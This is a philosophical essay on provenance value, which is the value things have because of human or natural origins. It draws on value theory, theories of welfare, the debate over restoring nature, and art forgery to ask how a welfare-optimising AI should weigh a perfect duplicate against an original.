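# Should advanced AI preserve the value people place on human and natural origins?

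## What it means to value where something came from

People often care how a thing came about as well as what it is like. They keep a chipped bowl because a great-grandfather carved it, and they travel far to see forest that nobody planted. Philosophers have argued for about a century over whether a thing's history can make it more valuable in its own right. The question now matters in practice because machines can copy or outdo human work, and an AI that could get the same result by an easier method has to decide whether the method matters.

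A grandmother sews a quilt over a winter for her grandson, and a machine makes a perfect duplicate, meaning a copy that no inspection could tell from the original, down to the crooked stitches in one corner. A welfare-optimising AI, meaning one that aims to make human lives go as well as possible, could supply either quilt. It could have the machine's quilt on the bed tomorrow, or it could take over the grandmother's errands so that she has time to sew, which would take her a winter and hurt her hands. Which should it do? If it chooses the machine's quilt, may it let the grandson believe that his grandmother made it?

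Whether there is reason to prefer a grandmother's quilt to a perfect duplicate depends on whether it has provenance value, the value a thing or outcome has because of how it came about, beyond its present qualities. Someone who buys hand-sewn quilts because they last longer is using origin as a sign of durability, and would switch to machine-stitched quilts as soon as they lasted as well. That sign doesn't help in choosing between perfect duplicates, which are equally durable. Any remaining reason to prefer the grandmother's quilt lies in the history itself, or in how people benefit from their beliefs about that history.

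Human-origin value is provenance value that depends on people having made or done the thing themselves, as with the quilt. Natural-origin value depends on a thing having arisen without human or machine design, as with a forest that grew wild. Human labour gives the quilt its special standing but would spoil the forest's. A machine threatens both kinds of value if it takes over making the quilt or shaping the forest.

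### Final, instrumental, intrinsic and extrinsic value

Final value is value a thing has for its own sake. A happy afternoon has it, if anything does. Instrumental value is value a thing has for what it leads to. Penicillin has it, and Langton (2007) points out in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that it had this value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe which of a thing's properties its value depends on. Intrinsic value depends on what the thing is like in itself, as the beauty of a quilt's pattern depends on its shapes and colours. Extrinsic value depends on properties the thing has through its relations to other things, such as its history or its maker. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley gives the example of a rare stamp, whose value the post office could wipe out by printing a few hundred million more, without altering the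 stamp itself.

Provenance value is extrinsic by definition. The dispute is over whether it can also be final.

Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, supplied the definition of intrinsic value that later writers argue about. A kind of value is intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". Moore meant that the same thing cannot have the value in one set of circumstances and lack it in another, and that anything exactly like that thing must have the value to the same degree. Two separate objects can be exactly alike in this sense, as two patches of colour can.

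So the quilts have equal intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes an earlier test of Moore's that gives the same result. The test is to consider whether a thing would be good if it existed in absolute isolation. A quilt's connection to a grandmother can't count under this test, because the quilt is considered without her.

A defender of the grandmother can accept all of this as a definition. The problem is a further assumption, traditional in moral philosophy, that whatever is good for its own sake must be good because of its internal properties. If so, the quilt's history can matter only for the sake of something else.

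### Can a history make something valuable for its own sake?

*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1996; first published in 1983) argued that the traditional assumption merges two separate distinctions. Final value contrasts with instrumental value, and intrinsic value contrasts with extrinsic value, but final value need not be intrinsic. In one of Korsgaard's examples, people who want a mink coat will not trade it for a plastic parka that keeps the cold out better, so they do not want it merely as a means. Yet the coat's value depends on facts outside it, including how human bodies respond to cold and what mink signifies.

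Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, used the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation as an example of value that depends on history alone. Kagan suggested that, although the pen is no longer useful, one could reasonably value it for its own sake because of its role in that event, and that its destruction would make the world worse. He presented this only as a possibility that philosophers should leave open, though many who cite the pen seem to remember a stronger claim.

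Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give the fullest defence, in *A Distinction in Value*. They think Korsgaard reached the right conclusion by a bad argument, because she confused what *confers* value on a thing with the *features* for which it has value. Human conventions make a chess move legal, but the move is legal because of the position on the board. Similarly, the grandson's affection might confer value on his quilt. If he loved it only for its colours, the value would still be intrinsic, and the duplicate would have it too. The quilt has provenance value only if its history is among the features he loves it for.

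Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give examples of things people value for their own sake because of their origin or history: an original painting, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, a wilderness that humans have never touched. One objection is that people value the dress only as a means to feeling connected with Diana. They answer that the wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress, but people can still value it for its own sake. They add that a wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never visit it. This second reply seems stronger, since people can't use a place as a means of contact with it if they can't reach it.

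A subtler objection is that the value may belong to the *fact* that a quilt by this grandmother exists, rather than to the quilt. Her having made it is an internal part of that fact, so Moore's picture would survive. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that if the wilderness's existence is good, that is because the wilderness itself is good. They also doubt that we respond only to facts when we respond to value. Facts are things one can bring about or promote, whereas a dress is something to cherish and a wilderness something to protect.

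An AI's designers would have to take a side on this. If the value lies in facts about existence, an AI can pursue it by producing more of them, say by arranging for more grandmothers to sew quilts. If it lies in this particular quilt, the AI's main task is to keep that quilt safe. Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, holds that new masterpieces could restore the quantity of value lost with the Mona Lisa and still not fully replace it. Matthes, however, argues in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* that only some historically valuable things are irreplaceable, and that which ones are is contingent. On this view, if the quilt burned, a second one from the same grandmother might be an adequate replacement.

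Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, rejects the famous examples. The pen matters because of what it helped to bring about, and the dress matters because Diana's life did; had she been a villain, the dress would have a different value. Each derives its value from something else, and on the usual accounts of final value, derived value cannot be final. Tucker says these objects have sentimental value, which is value *for* particular people, and insists that this does not make it unimportant. This is a good argument against anyone who defines final value as underived. But Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen openly say that the dress's value comes from the importance of something else, so they would have to hold that derived value can still be final. Tucker also concedes that the untouched forest may escape his argument, since it is unclear what its value would derive from.

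If Tucker is right, the quilt's value lies in its relation to the people who love the grandmother. One can reach a similar conclusion without denying that the value is final. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) grants that people value mementos for their own sake, because they value the connection and want nothing further from it, but treats it as a separate question whether the reasons apply on the memento's behalf. Nobody protects a quilt for the quilt's benefit. The natural beneficiary is the grandson, which leads to theories of welfare.

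### What three theories of welfare imply about the quilts

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of what is good for a person into three kinds that philosophers still use. On hedonistic theories, the best life is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

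A hedonistic AI would judge each quilt by the pleasure it brings everyone involved. The grandson may well enjoy a quilt more when he thinks his grandmother made it, but he would enjoy it just as much if that belief were false. The best plan by this standard may therefore be to give him the machine's quilt with a forged note pinned to it. A hedonist can object that he might find out, or that his grandmother would have enjoyed the sewing, and in most real families these objections would matter a lot. But if he never finds out and she dislikes sewing, the hedonist has no remaining reason to object on his behalf.

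A broader notion of pleasure does not solve this problem. On the view Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism, one experience is better for a person than another if the person prefers it. This view can explain why Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life so that he could think, may have been better off in torment. But it counts only preferences about features of life that a person can detect by introspection, and a person cannot detect an undiscovered lie that way. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies a whole simulated life, raises the same problem for hedonism on a larger scale.

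Desire-fulfilment theories seem to handle the grandson's case better. He wants a quilt that his grandmother made, and the machine's quilt leaves that desire unfulfilled whether or not he ever learns of it. But the same reasoning counts every desire, whatever it is about. In Parfit's case, usually known as the stranger on the train, someone meets a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without the sympathiser ever hearing of it. If all fulfilled desires count, the recovery has made the sympathiser's life go better. Parfit found this implausible and rejected the unrestricted theory because of it.

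His replacement, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. The desire not to be deceived qualifies, so on this theory an undiscovered lie is bad for its victim. The grandson's wish for his grandmother's quilt plausibly qualifies too, since it concerns what he owns and what she did for him. Preferences about natural origins are less likely to qualify. Suppose he also wants a forest on another continent, which he will never see, to stay wild. That desire looks much more like the one about the stranger. Parfit's example of an exiled parent suggests which desires count. If an avalanche kills the exile's child and the exile never hears of it, the exile's life is no worse. But if the children's lives fail because of mistakes the exile made in raising them, the exile's life is worse, because being a successful parent was one of the exile's own aims. By the same reasoning, the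 desire for the forest to stay wild would count for a ranger who had spent a career keeping it that way, but not for the grandson.

An AI could also work on the desire and leave the quilt alone. Parfit imagines somebody who injects you with a harmless but addictive drug and supplies it for life. Every morning you strongly want a dose, and every morning you get one. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, you have benefited. Parfit thought this wrong and preferred theories that look to a person's desires about life as a whole, which in this case include the desire not to be an addict. An AI that gave people a craving for machine-made quilts, and then met it, would score well on the summing version for the same bad reason. (Whether the grandson's original wish would survive if he were well informed is another matter.)

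What an objective list theory implies depends on what the list includes. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge and the development of one's abilities among the goods, and being deceived or manipulated among the bads. An AI that followed this list could not use the forged note, even with a grandson who would rather not know. On the Success Theory, deception is bad for people because they do not want it. A list theorist reverses that explanation, holding that people do not want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

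Parfit's sample covers origins only through honesty, though. If the AI delivers the machine's quilt and says where it came from, it has violated nothing on the list. William Frankena's much longer list of things good in themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, includes mutual affection and experiences of achievement. One could argue from the first of these that a grandmother's winter of work is part of a loving relationship and that the machine's quilt is not. But Frankena has no explicit entry for untouched wilderness, which the encyclopedia notes as a conspicuous omission, and an AI given his list would have the same gap.

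### Good for someone, or simply good

All three theories concern what is good *for* a person. If provenance matters to the grandson's welfare, his life goes worse with the duplicate. One might claim instead that the world is worse when a machine's product replaces the original, even if nobody's life is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a villain named John, whose good health is good for him but may still be a bad thing.

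Kagan's remark about Lincoln's pen is a claim about the world. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are more cautious about their own example, Diana's dress, and wonder whether anyone really thinks the world is better because it exists. Some philosophers go further and deny that anything can be good without being good for someone. By contrast, Matthes's *Engaging with the Past* questions the common assumption that people should value a thing's history only if they have a personal stake in it. It mentions the Parthenon and the redwood forests among the things people value for their history.

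The two claims rarely have different implications for the quilt, because nearly everything that matters about it depends on two people who love each other. They do have different implications for a wild valley that nobody will ever visit. If the valley has natural-origin value apart from anyone's welfare, a welfare-optimising AI with a flawless theory of welfare could still clear it for timber and replant it without counting any loss. To prevent that, its designers would have to give it some aim besides making human lives go well.

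## The argument that restored nature is worth less than the original

Mining and timber companies already promise to restore land to its original state after using it, and an AI might one day make the same offer about a wild valley. Doug Anthony, then Australia's deputy prime minister, suggested that sand-mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public knew more about the companies' reclamation work. The commissioners of an official inquiry into the island had rejected that reasoning. They held that even if the companies got every plant to grow back, mining would forever destroy the impression of "a wild, uncultivated island refuge".

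In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot tried to show that the commissioners were being reasonable, not just sentimental. Philosophers still debate restored land largely in his terms.

### Elliot's argument

Elliot imagines a company that wants to mine beach sand for rutile, an ore of titanium. The mining will destroy a large area of dunes and the plants on them. Everyone involved, including the company, agrees that the dunes are valuable apart from any use people make of them. But the company promises to rebuild them afterwards, and argues that the loss is therefore only temporary. This argument relies on what Elliot calls the restoration thesis, the claim that re-creating a destroyed natural area restores its full value.

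To make the thesis as hard to reject as he can, he imagines a restoration so good that even a close inspection would not reveal the mining, though he says real restorations are notoriously ineffective. (He notes in a footnote that the minerals would still be missing.) If the dunes matter only for their variety of species or their striking landforms, the mining causes no permanent loss of value, because the company could in principle restore both. Conservationists therefore need to identify something valuable that engineers can't restore. Elliot proposes naturalness, by which he roughly means being unmodified by human activity. It comes in degrees, and most farmland has very little of it. Replacing the dunes' grasses wouldn't change the fact that the company had dug the dunes up.

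Elliot rejects the answer an engineer might give, that two places exactly alike must be equally valuable. This answer extends Moore's principle about intrinsic value to value of every kind. Elliot replies that it begs the question, since it assumes that nothing outside the landscape, including how it came about, could affect its worth. People don't accept that assumption about other things. In one example, the local council wants to lay sewer pipes where a sculpture stands in Elliot's garden, and the sculpture is too fragile to move. The council's engineer offers a replica that no expert could tell from the original. Elliot might prefer the replica to nothing, but he would not accept it as full compensation, and not only because of the money. In another example, someone gives him what looks like a Vermeer for his birthday, and he then learns that it is an exact replica of a Vermeer that no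 longer exists. In the last, he treasures a delicate carving until he discovers that it is made from the bone of a person killed for the purpose, after which he can no longer value it as he did, even though the carving itself hasn't changed.

These examples make a good case that origins can matter, but a much weaker one that a natural origin is better than a human one. The sculpture and the Vermeer are precious partly because of who made them, and a murder ruins the carving. Nobody values any of these objects for being untouched by people. Amitani, in *再生された自然はニセの自然か* ("Is restored nature fake nature?"), distinguishes two claims. The first is that a thing can be worth more than its duplicate because of the process that produced it. The second, which needs its own support, is that the particular process that formed a wild forest gives it more value than a restoration project would.

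Elliot looks for that support in three versions of a story about John, who loves wilderness. In the first, a "utilitarian-minded super-technologist" captures John and plugs him into an experience machine that gives him the sensations of a hike through spectacular country. The captor reasons much as a hedonistic AI would. In the second, kidnappers lead John blindfolded into a forest of plastic trees, and he is thrilled. In the third, the forest is real, but miners once felled it and tore up the ground, and restorers have since brought back the same species of trees and animals. John believes the forest is pristine.

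Elliot thinks that John gets less than he wants each time. The restored forest, he says, has incomparably more value than the plastic one, but it is still a product of contrivance, and John wants a forest that isn't. Elliot explains the appeal of wild forests and rivers by saying that they represent "the world outside our dominion". The American conservationist John Muir valued the Hetch Hetchy Valley as a place that people had not shaped, and Elliot thinks Muir would have changed his valuation at once if he had learned that it was an elaborate artefact.

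Elliot concedes that naturalness is only one of the things that make a landscape valuable, and that other considerations may still justify the mine. He accepts that natural things such as diseases can be bad, that natural fires and eruptions can change a landscape for the worse, and that artificially turning barren land into something richer may be an improvement. He also admits that utilitarians will agree with him only when people's preferences or pleasures happen to support his conclusion, and he doubts that they usually do. This last concession matters most for a welfare-optimising AI, because the conservationists Elliot defends would object to some restoration proposals even if they maximised everyone's welfare.

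Elliot later took the stronger position, in a 1997 book also called *Faking Nature*, that naturalness always adds value. He answered the obvious counterexample of earthquakes by separating the value of an earthquake from the value of its consequences. Amitani objects that if engineers set off an earthquake in a place with no living things, it might be worth more than an identical natural one, as a technical achievement. This objection seems fair, but it applies only to the book's general principle. The argument about the dunes needs only the claim that naturalness adds value to places like the dunes.

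### Katz on artefacts and domination

In *The Big Lie*, Eric Katz (1992) argues that a restored forest isn't nature at all, and that making one is itself morally troubling. This is much harsher than Elliot's view that a restored forest is worth less than the original. Katz compares restoration to hiding a carpet stain under furniture.

Katz gives the reasoning most clearly in a later book, *Anne Frank's Tree* (2015), which says that artefacts exist only because somebody wanted them for a purpose. Natural things have no such purpose, and much of their value lies in their freedom from human control. A restored dune system exists because people designed it, so it is an artefact, however useful or beautiful it is. Katz also thinks that restoration expresses the human wish to dominate nature, and that it encourages people to believe they can manage natural processes better than nature does. If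 they come to believe this, Katz argues, words like "preservation" will lose their meaning. Katz and Hargrove (2015), in *Geoengineering, Restoration, and the Construction of Nature*, describe the result as a world that has become a garden or a zoo and needs continual management.

Katz allows for degrees. He imagines several ways in which a healthy wolf population might return to a region that had lost its wolves. Wild wolves might wander in from Canada, or people might capture some and move them, or breed them in captivity, or clone them. Katz says that the results differ in value even if the wolves thrive equally well in every case. (De-extinction, the attempt to bring back lost species, would presumably come near the bottom of his scale.)

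The charge that restoration produces artefacts is at least clear, but the charge of domination is harder to use. Katz owns a house on Fire Island, New York, where Hurricane Sandy swept away the dunes in 2012. He wanted the community to rebuild them with as little intervention as possible and without sea walls, and he says that even this would be domination. But if rebuilding the dunes is both domination and the best policy, calling something domination doesn't settle whether to do it. His account of restorers' motives has a similar problem. When a critic, Yeuk-Sze Lo, suggested that people might restore bamboo for the sake of pandas, Katz answered that the real beneficiaries are people who like looking at pandas. It is hard to see what restorers could do that he would not redescribe as serving people.

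Katz also said in 1992 that Exxon should clean up the Alaskan waters it had polluted, as a way of "making the best of a bad situation". The philosopher Ned Hettinger, in his teaching outline of the essay, doubts that Katz can consistently say this. If restoration turns a place into an artefact, it degrades the place further, so Katz could recommend the clean-up for people's sake but apparently not for nature's.

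### Is there a line between nature and artefact?

In *The Nature of Artifacts*, Vogel (2003) disputes the distinction between artefacts and nature that Katz relies on. Humans evolved like every other species, Vogel argues, so there is no reason to place only their products outside nature. Vogel adds that no artefact is only what its maker intended, because makers have to use materials and forces that they did not create and can't fully control. Some makers even give up control on purpose. Steve Packard, who restored oak savanna in the American Midwest, described his aim as setting in motion processes that people don't fully control or understand, and compared it with raising a child. In a later book, *Thinking like a Mall*, Vogel argues that restorers use wildness throughout their work rather than producing it at the end.

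Katz answers that Packard had a definite ecosystem in mind, the savanna as it was before European settlers came, so he was more like a parent who has decided that the baby will be a concert pianist. This is partly right, but Packard's plan covered how the savanna would start, and such a plan can leave it a good deal of freedom later. Katz also replies that the place will always differ from what would have grown there without interference. That is true, but it is a point about the savanna's history, and it would hold even if the savanna were not an artefact. With this reply, Katz more or less falls back on Elliot's argument.

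Elliot's argument can work without a sharp line between the natural and the human-made. Even if human activity is as natural as a beaver's, the argument is unaffected if we replace "natural" throughout with "unmodified by human activity". John cares whether people shaped the forest, much as someone might care whether a friend's praise was prompted, even though prompted praise is also a product of nature. People have now affected almost every place on earth, but this doesn't matter much to the argument, because a valley with a little soot in its soil still has a very different past from a replanted mine.

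Vogel shows, though, that "unnatural" can't serve as a criticism by itself. He wants people to decide what to do with landscapes through democratic argument, whereas Katz fears that voters would consider only human interests and approve a world that environmentalists would find abhorrent. Katz would have the same worry about an AI that simply followed majority preference.

### Fakes that fool nobody, and values that people merely hold

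Peter Losin, in a review also titled *Faking Nature* (1986), objects to Elliot's vocabulary. He argues that forging and faking are kinds of deception, and that restorers normally deceive nobody. He says Elliot could not have made his case with a neutral word such as "facsimile". Amitani defends the word "fake", arguing that a visitor who reasonably mistakes a restored forest for an ancient one has a false belief about it, whatever the restorers intended.

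A simpler defence is that Elliot's argument doesn't depend on deception. He is disappointed in the replica Vermeer *because* he knows it is a replica. If the restorers put up a sign at the forest gate giving the date of planting, they would mislead no one, and the forest would still lack the history that John wants. The objection does weaken the stories about John, which are persuasive partly because he is kidnapped and lied to. Without the kidnapping and the lies, John in the third story knows that he is in a restored forest and would rather be in an old one, which is a milder complaint than Elliot's version suggests.

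Losin's more serious charge is that Elliot infers that something is valuable from the fact that someone values it. Seeing my desk shows that it is visible, but valuing wild dunes more than restored ones doesn't show that they are more valuable. The charge has some basis, since Elliot's examples are all reports of how he or someone else would react. But he claims only a "prima facie case", and moral philosophers rarely have much to go on besides considered reactions, so the question is how good these reactions are as evidence.

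Elliot gives an example from his own life. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash whose trees were tall, straight and evenly spaced. Then he learned that it was a plantation, which explained the spacing, and that it had replaced original forest lost to fire. He now perceives the trees differently and values them less. He takes this to show that people judge landscapes in light of what they know, as they do paintings, rather than simply having feelings about them. The story suggests that a preference for wild forest can come from knowing more. It is still a preference, though, and someone else might have learned the same facts and admired the foresters.

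Martin Krieger had already made an argument that casts doubt on this reasoning in "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?", published in *Science* in 1973. Los Angeles County officials had put up artificial trees, with factory-made leaves wired to plumbing pipes, on a roadside strip where the soil was too shallow for real ones. Vandals tore some of them down. Krieger guessed that very little was wrong with the trees. He argued that people learn to want rare environments, partly through advertising, so public policy could teach them to want substitutes that are easier to supply.

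Elliot's plastic forest example addresses only half of Krieger's proposal. John's kidnappers trick him, whereas Krieger would re-educate him openly. If John had learned to love plastic gum trees and knew they were plastic, Elliot could not point to any false belief. Anyone who still objected would have to hold either that wild forest is better whatever anyone wants, or that it is bad for people to have others manage their desires. Parfit's case of the induced drug craving supports the second view, but that view concerns John's welfare and gives no reason to protect a forest that nobody cares about.

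### Preventing damage and repairing it

Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature*, thinks that Elliot chose the wrong comparison from the art world. Light calls a restoration malicious if the promise to restore serves as an excuse for the destruction, and benevolent if it repairs a past harm and was never an excuse for it. Light compares malicious restoration to forgery, but benevolent restoration to the repair of a damaged painting. If a truck accident damaged the middle panel of a three-panel painting and a skilled restorer repaired it, it would be odd to say that the museum now had two panels of art and one fake.

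Light uses the comparison to ask what would be wrong with cutting down Elliot's mountain ash plantation and planting another, if the plantation is a mere substitute. An AI that had rebuilt a forest once might see no harm in doing it again for every new pipeline. Light answers that the plantation may by now be part of something larger, such as a wildlife corridor between two protected areas, as the repaired panel is part of the painting. This seems right, and Elliot could accept it, since his argument allows restored land to have a history worth keeping.

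But Light admits that the comparison with art restoration does not show that restored nature is worth as much as the original. In 1972 a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer, and the Vatican's restorers rebuilt the missing fragments from a plaster cast. Light accepts the philosopher Mark Sagoff's view that the result is no longer purely a Michelangelo. Most ecological restoration also adds new material, so even the benevolent kind often produces something less valuable than the original. Light exempts work that only cleans up a site, or removes invasive plants so that the native ones can re-establish themselves. He disagrees with Elliot less about what restored land is worth than about how much that matters in deciding whether to restore it.

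He is more persuasive about restoration as an excuse for damage. He imagines a mad curator who finds that the *Pietà* no longer fits through a doorway, and makes a plaster cast so that he can knock off the Madonna's nose and replace it later. The cast might be identical to the one the real restorers used. The curator's plan is outrageous because his ability to repair the statue has become his reason for breaking it.

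Amitani points out that the word "malicious" is unfortunate, because a mining company might sincerely believe that its mine will do more good than harm. Amitani prefers to ask whether a restoration is part of a development plan or independent of one, and thinks this matters more to the decision than the land's origin. This is a better question because it concerns the proposed deal rather than the company's state of mind.

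Elliot distinguishes the naturalness of a wilderness from the means people use to protect it. He grants some truth to the objection that the wilderness inside a national park is also an artefact, because human policy creates the park and sets its boundaries and rules. But he values the place's causal continuity with its own past, and drawing a boundary around a forest doesn't interrupt that continuity as mining it would. Preventing damage can therefore preserve this continuity, while repairing damage can't bring it back.

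The answer works well for a fence. It is less clear that it works for a park where managers decide which areas to burn and how many deer may live there, and even less clear for one where an AI adjusts every population each night. Such an AI might prevent all visible damage but cause almost everything that happened in the park. By Elliot's standard, an AI that kept bulldozers out would preserve more than one that kept everything in perfect balance.

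### An AI that could rebuild an ecosystem exactly

Elliot advised environmentalists to argue first that restorations fail in practice, because people with many different values can accept that argument. Environmentalists could not use it against an AI that made no mistakes. In his 1997 book, Elliot also stressed the temporary loss of value between a place's destruction and the end of its restoration. Amitani observes that this loss is usually enough to count against a development without any claim about origins. But an AI that could rebuild the dunes in a weekend would almost eliminate this loss. The better the AI became at restoring land, the more the case against destruction would depend on the disputed claim about origins.

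If that claim is correct and a company asks the AI to mine untouched dunes and then rebuild them, the AI should count the break in their history as a permanent loss, even if the copy would be perfect. Elliot allows that other considerations may be decisive, so a strong enough need for the titanium could justify the mining, but he offers no way of measuring the loss that this need must outweigh. Keeping the work secret wouldn't prevent the loss. Elliot says that if someone swapped his Vermeer for a replica overnight, he would have lost something valuable without knowing it.

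If the dunes are already in ruins, their history is broken whether or not the AI acts, so that loss gives it no reason to leave them as they are. Elliot's argument even favours repair, since he thinks a restored forest is worth much more than a plastic one. But it does affect the choice of method. Elliot's book distinguishes restoring the same forest, which survives the process, from creating a new forest of the same type, and suggests that the first is worth more. So the AI would have some reason to remove the poison and the weeds and let the surviving plants spread, even if it could build an exact replica from nothing.

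It is harder to say how long the AI should be willing to wait for a forest to regrow unaided. A forest that regrew over two centuries would have a more natural history than one the AI assembled in a week, but animals and visitors would have to do without it in the meantime. Amitani argues that anyone who ignores this temporary loss must always prefer the slow regrowth where it is possible, and that few people would accept this. A reasonable AI might well plant the trees. If the mining company then cited the new forest as evidence that it could safely clear the next valley, the AI could agree that the repair had gone well and still count the loss of the next valley in full.

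## What the debate over art forgery shows about origins

Elliot's story about a replica Vermeer has a famous real counterpart. In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, a newly discovered picture. Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, declared it Vermeer's masterpiece. *Forgeries and art evaluation* (Kulka, 2005) opens with a passage in which Bredius wrote of "a wonderful moment in the life of a lover of art".

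The picture was by Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whose own work critics had dismissed. According to Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, van Meegeren meant to humiliate them by revealing the trick, but the first fake made so much money that he painted more than a dozen. He collected old canvases, crushed his own lapis lazuli and used only badger-hair brushes, so that no modern bristle would stick in the paint. After the war, investigators arrested him as a collaborator over the sale of a supposed Vermeer to Hermann Göring. According to the New Statesman (2021), he spent six weeks in jail before saying that he had painted it himself, and no one believed him. The investigators asked him to demonstrate his methods, so he began a new picture, *Jesus among the Doctors*. A court sentenced him to a year in prison for forgery, and he died of a heart attack in December 1947.

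The Emmaus canvas looked the same after van Meegeren confessed to forging it, and philosophers disagree about what its admirers lost. Their differences matter more now because an AI could do things that van Meegeren couldn't. He painted new pictures in roughly Vermeer's manner. An AI with good enough tools could hang a perfect duplicate of a real Vermeer without telling anyone, hang the duplicate and label it as a duplicate, or paint something new and label it as an AI's work.

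### Beauty, originality and the trained eye

Alfred Lessing, in "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), answered that the admirers had lost no beauty. Van Meegeren's pictures lack originality, because Vermeer had worked out that way of painting nearly three centuries earlier. But for Lessing, originality concerns a picture's place in the history of art, not how good it is to look at. The writer Arthur Koestler was harsher. Dutton reports that he thought anyone who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing, but would not want a reproduction they couldn't tell apart from it, is confused at best and a snob at worst.

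Lessing's theory would be very convenient for a welfare-optimising AI. If Lessing is right, a duplicate of a Vermeer would be just as beautiful as the original. It would mislead historians if it were kept secret, but an honest label would prevent that. The AI's own pictures could also be beautiful, and they could be original if it painted in a way that nobody had tried before.

But a lack of originality doesn't seem to be quite what is wrong with forgeries. Dutton points out that van Meegeren invented the heavy-lidded, sunken eyes in his faces. He also imagines a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he had composed and rehearsed. Lessing could reply that by originality he meant a new way of painting, not new details in a face. That reply doesn't help with the musician, who copied nobody but still misled his audience much as a forger does.

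In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman argued that people can't separate looking at a picture from knowing what it is. Suppose a visitor can't tell a Vermeer from a forgery of it. Goodman held that knowing which is the forgery already makes an aesthetic difference to her. The knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference she could learn to see, and it changes how she looks now by making her looking practice for seeing that difference.

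Van Meegeren's career fits this account well. A knowledgeable amateur can now tell his pictures from Vermeers, though the best experts of the 1930s could not. Allesøe (2018), in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, sets out Goodman's explanation. Each fake that the experts accepted joined the set of pictures they used to judge the next one, so their idea of a Vermeer shifted towards van Meegeren's style. Once they knew which pictures were his, they could take them out of that set and compare the two painters. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, argues that this kind of distortion is a central harm of forgery and that philosophers have neglected it.

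This is a good reason for an AI to label its new pictures, since unlabelled machine-made Vermeers could distort people's idea of Vermeer on a much larger scale. A label on an exact copy would also give visitors the information Goodman thought they needed. But the argument from distortion gives little reason to object to the secret duplicate, because it has every visible feature of the real Vermeer and visitors would learn nothing false from it about how Vermeers look.

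Critics have asked why Goodman's difference should count as aesthetic. Allesøe thinks that sorting pictures by author is more a job for an archivist, and the encyclopedia article *Art, Authenticity in* objects that Goodman conflates an aesthetic difference with one that is merely relevant to aesthetics. A more serious problem for this report is that his argument weakens as copies improve. Hopkins (2005), in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, distinguishes whether two pictures can differ aesthetically for someone who can't tell them apart *now* from whether they can differ if nobody will *ever* be able to. Goodman argues that the pictures already differ aesthetically for the visitor because she might later learn to tell them apart. If nobody ever can, she has nothing to learn, and looking at them now can't be practice for seeing the difference.

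Goodman anticipated this and replied that a proof that nobody would ever see a difference would have to come from something other than looking, which is awkward for people who think that aesthetic differences are simply visible ones. Hopkins shows that this reply doesn't work against a more careful opponent, who holds that two pictures differ aesthetically only if someone *could come* to tell them apart. This opponent can accept everything Goodman said about learning, and has no objection to using laboratory tests to find out whether two pictures meet the condition. Hopkins writes that Goodman's refusal to give way looks like "stubborn resistance to the logic of his own view".

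Hopkins tries to repair Goodman's theory by arguing that what people believe about a picture can change how it looks to them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who imagined a society that makes "guernicas" instead of paintings. These are versions of Picasso's *Guernica* moulded in relief like maps of different terrain. To people used to those, Picasso's flat canvas might look cold and lifeless instead of violent. Similarly, a viewer might see either of two identical pictures as ground-breaking, but if only one of them *was* ground-breaking, the experience is correct only for that one. Hopkins admits that he hasn't proved that people can have exactly this kind of experience. If they can, a perfect duplicate can differ aesthetically from its original for ever. But the difference comes from the pictures' history, not from anything a trained eye might discover, so the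 repair gives up the most distinctive part of Goodman's theory.

Goodman's argument would apply to an AI's copy unless the AI could guarantee that the copy was perfect. Confidence would not be enough, since Bredius was also confident in his judgment and was wrong.

### Forgery as a false claim to an achievement

Dutton's own explanation starts with a listener, Smith, who is dazzled by the speed and control in a piano recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. A friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, though every note sounds as it did before. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because he was listening to something a person did within certain limits, and part of the achievement in playing Liszt is doing it with ten fingers.

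Dutton argues that every art involves performance in this sense, even when the audience sees only the result. Italian painters of the fifteenth century had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi used it to cover the robe. A viewer who notices only a pleasant arrangement of colours misses much of what the painter did. A forgery is wrong, then, because it misrepresents an achievement. Van Meegeren imitated a seventeenth-century style in the twentieth century, which is a different achievement from developing that style, however good the result.

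Dutton's argument applies even to perfect copies, because it does not depend on anyone being able to detect them. It holds even if Smith never hears what the engineers did. The argument also does not depend on famous names. Dutton allows that if some decent stanzas by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, readers' opinion of them should not change much.

It also extends well beyond art. Dutton notes that people already speak of a student's performance in an examination. If a student hands in an answer that an AI wrote, it may match word for word what she would have written after another year's study, and it still misrepresents what she has done. The same holds for a proof or a climb. (The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom have tested whether ordinary people judge art in this way.)

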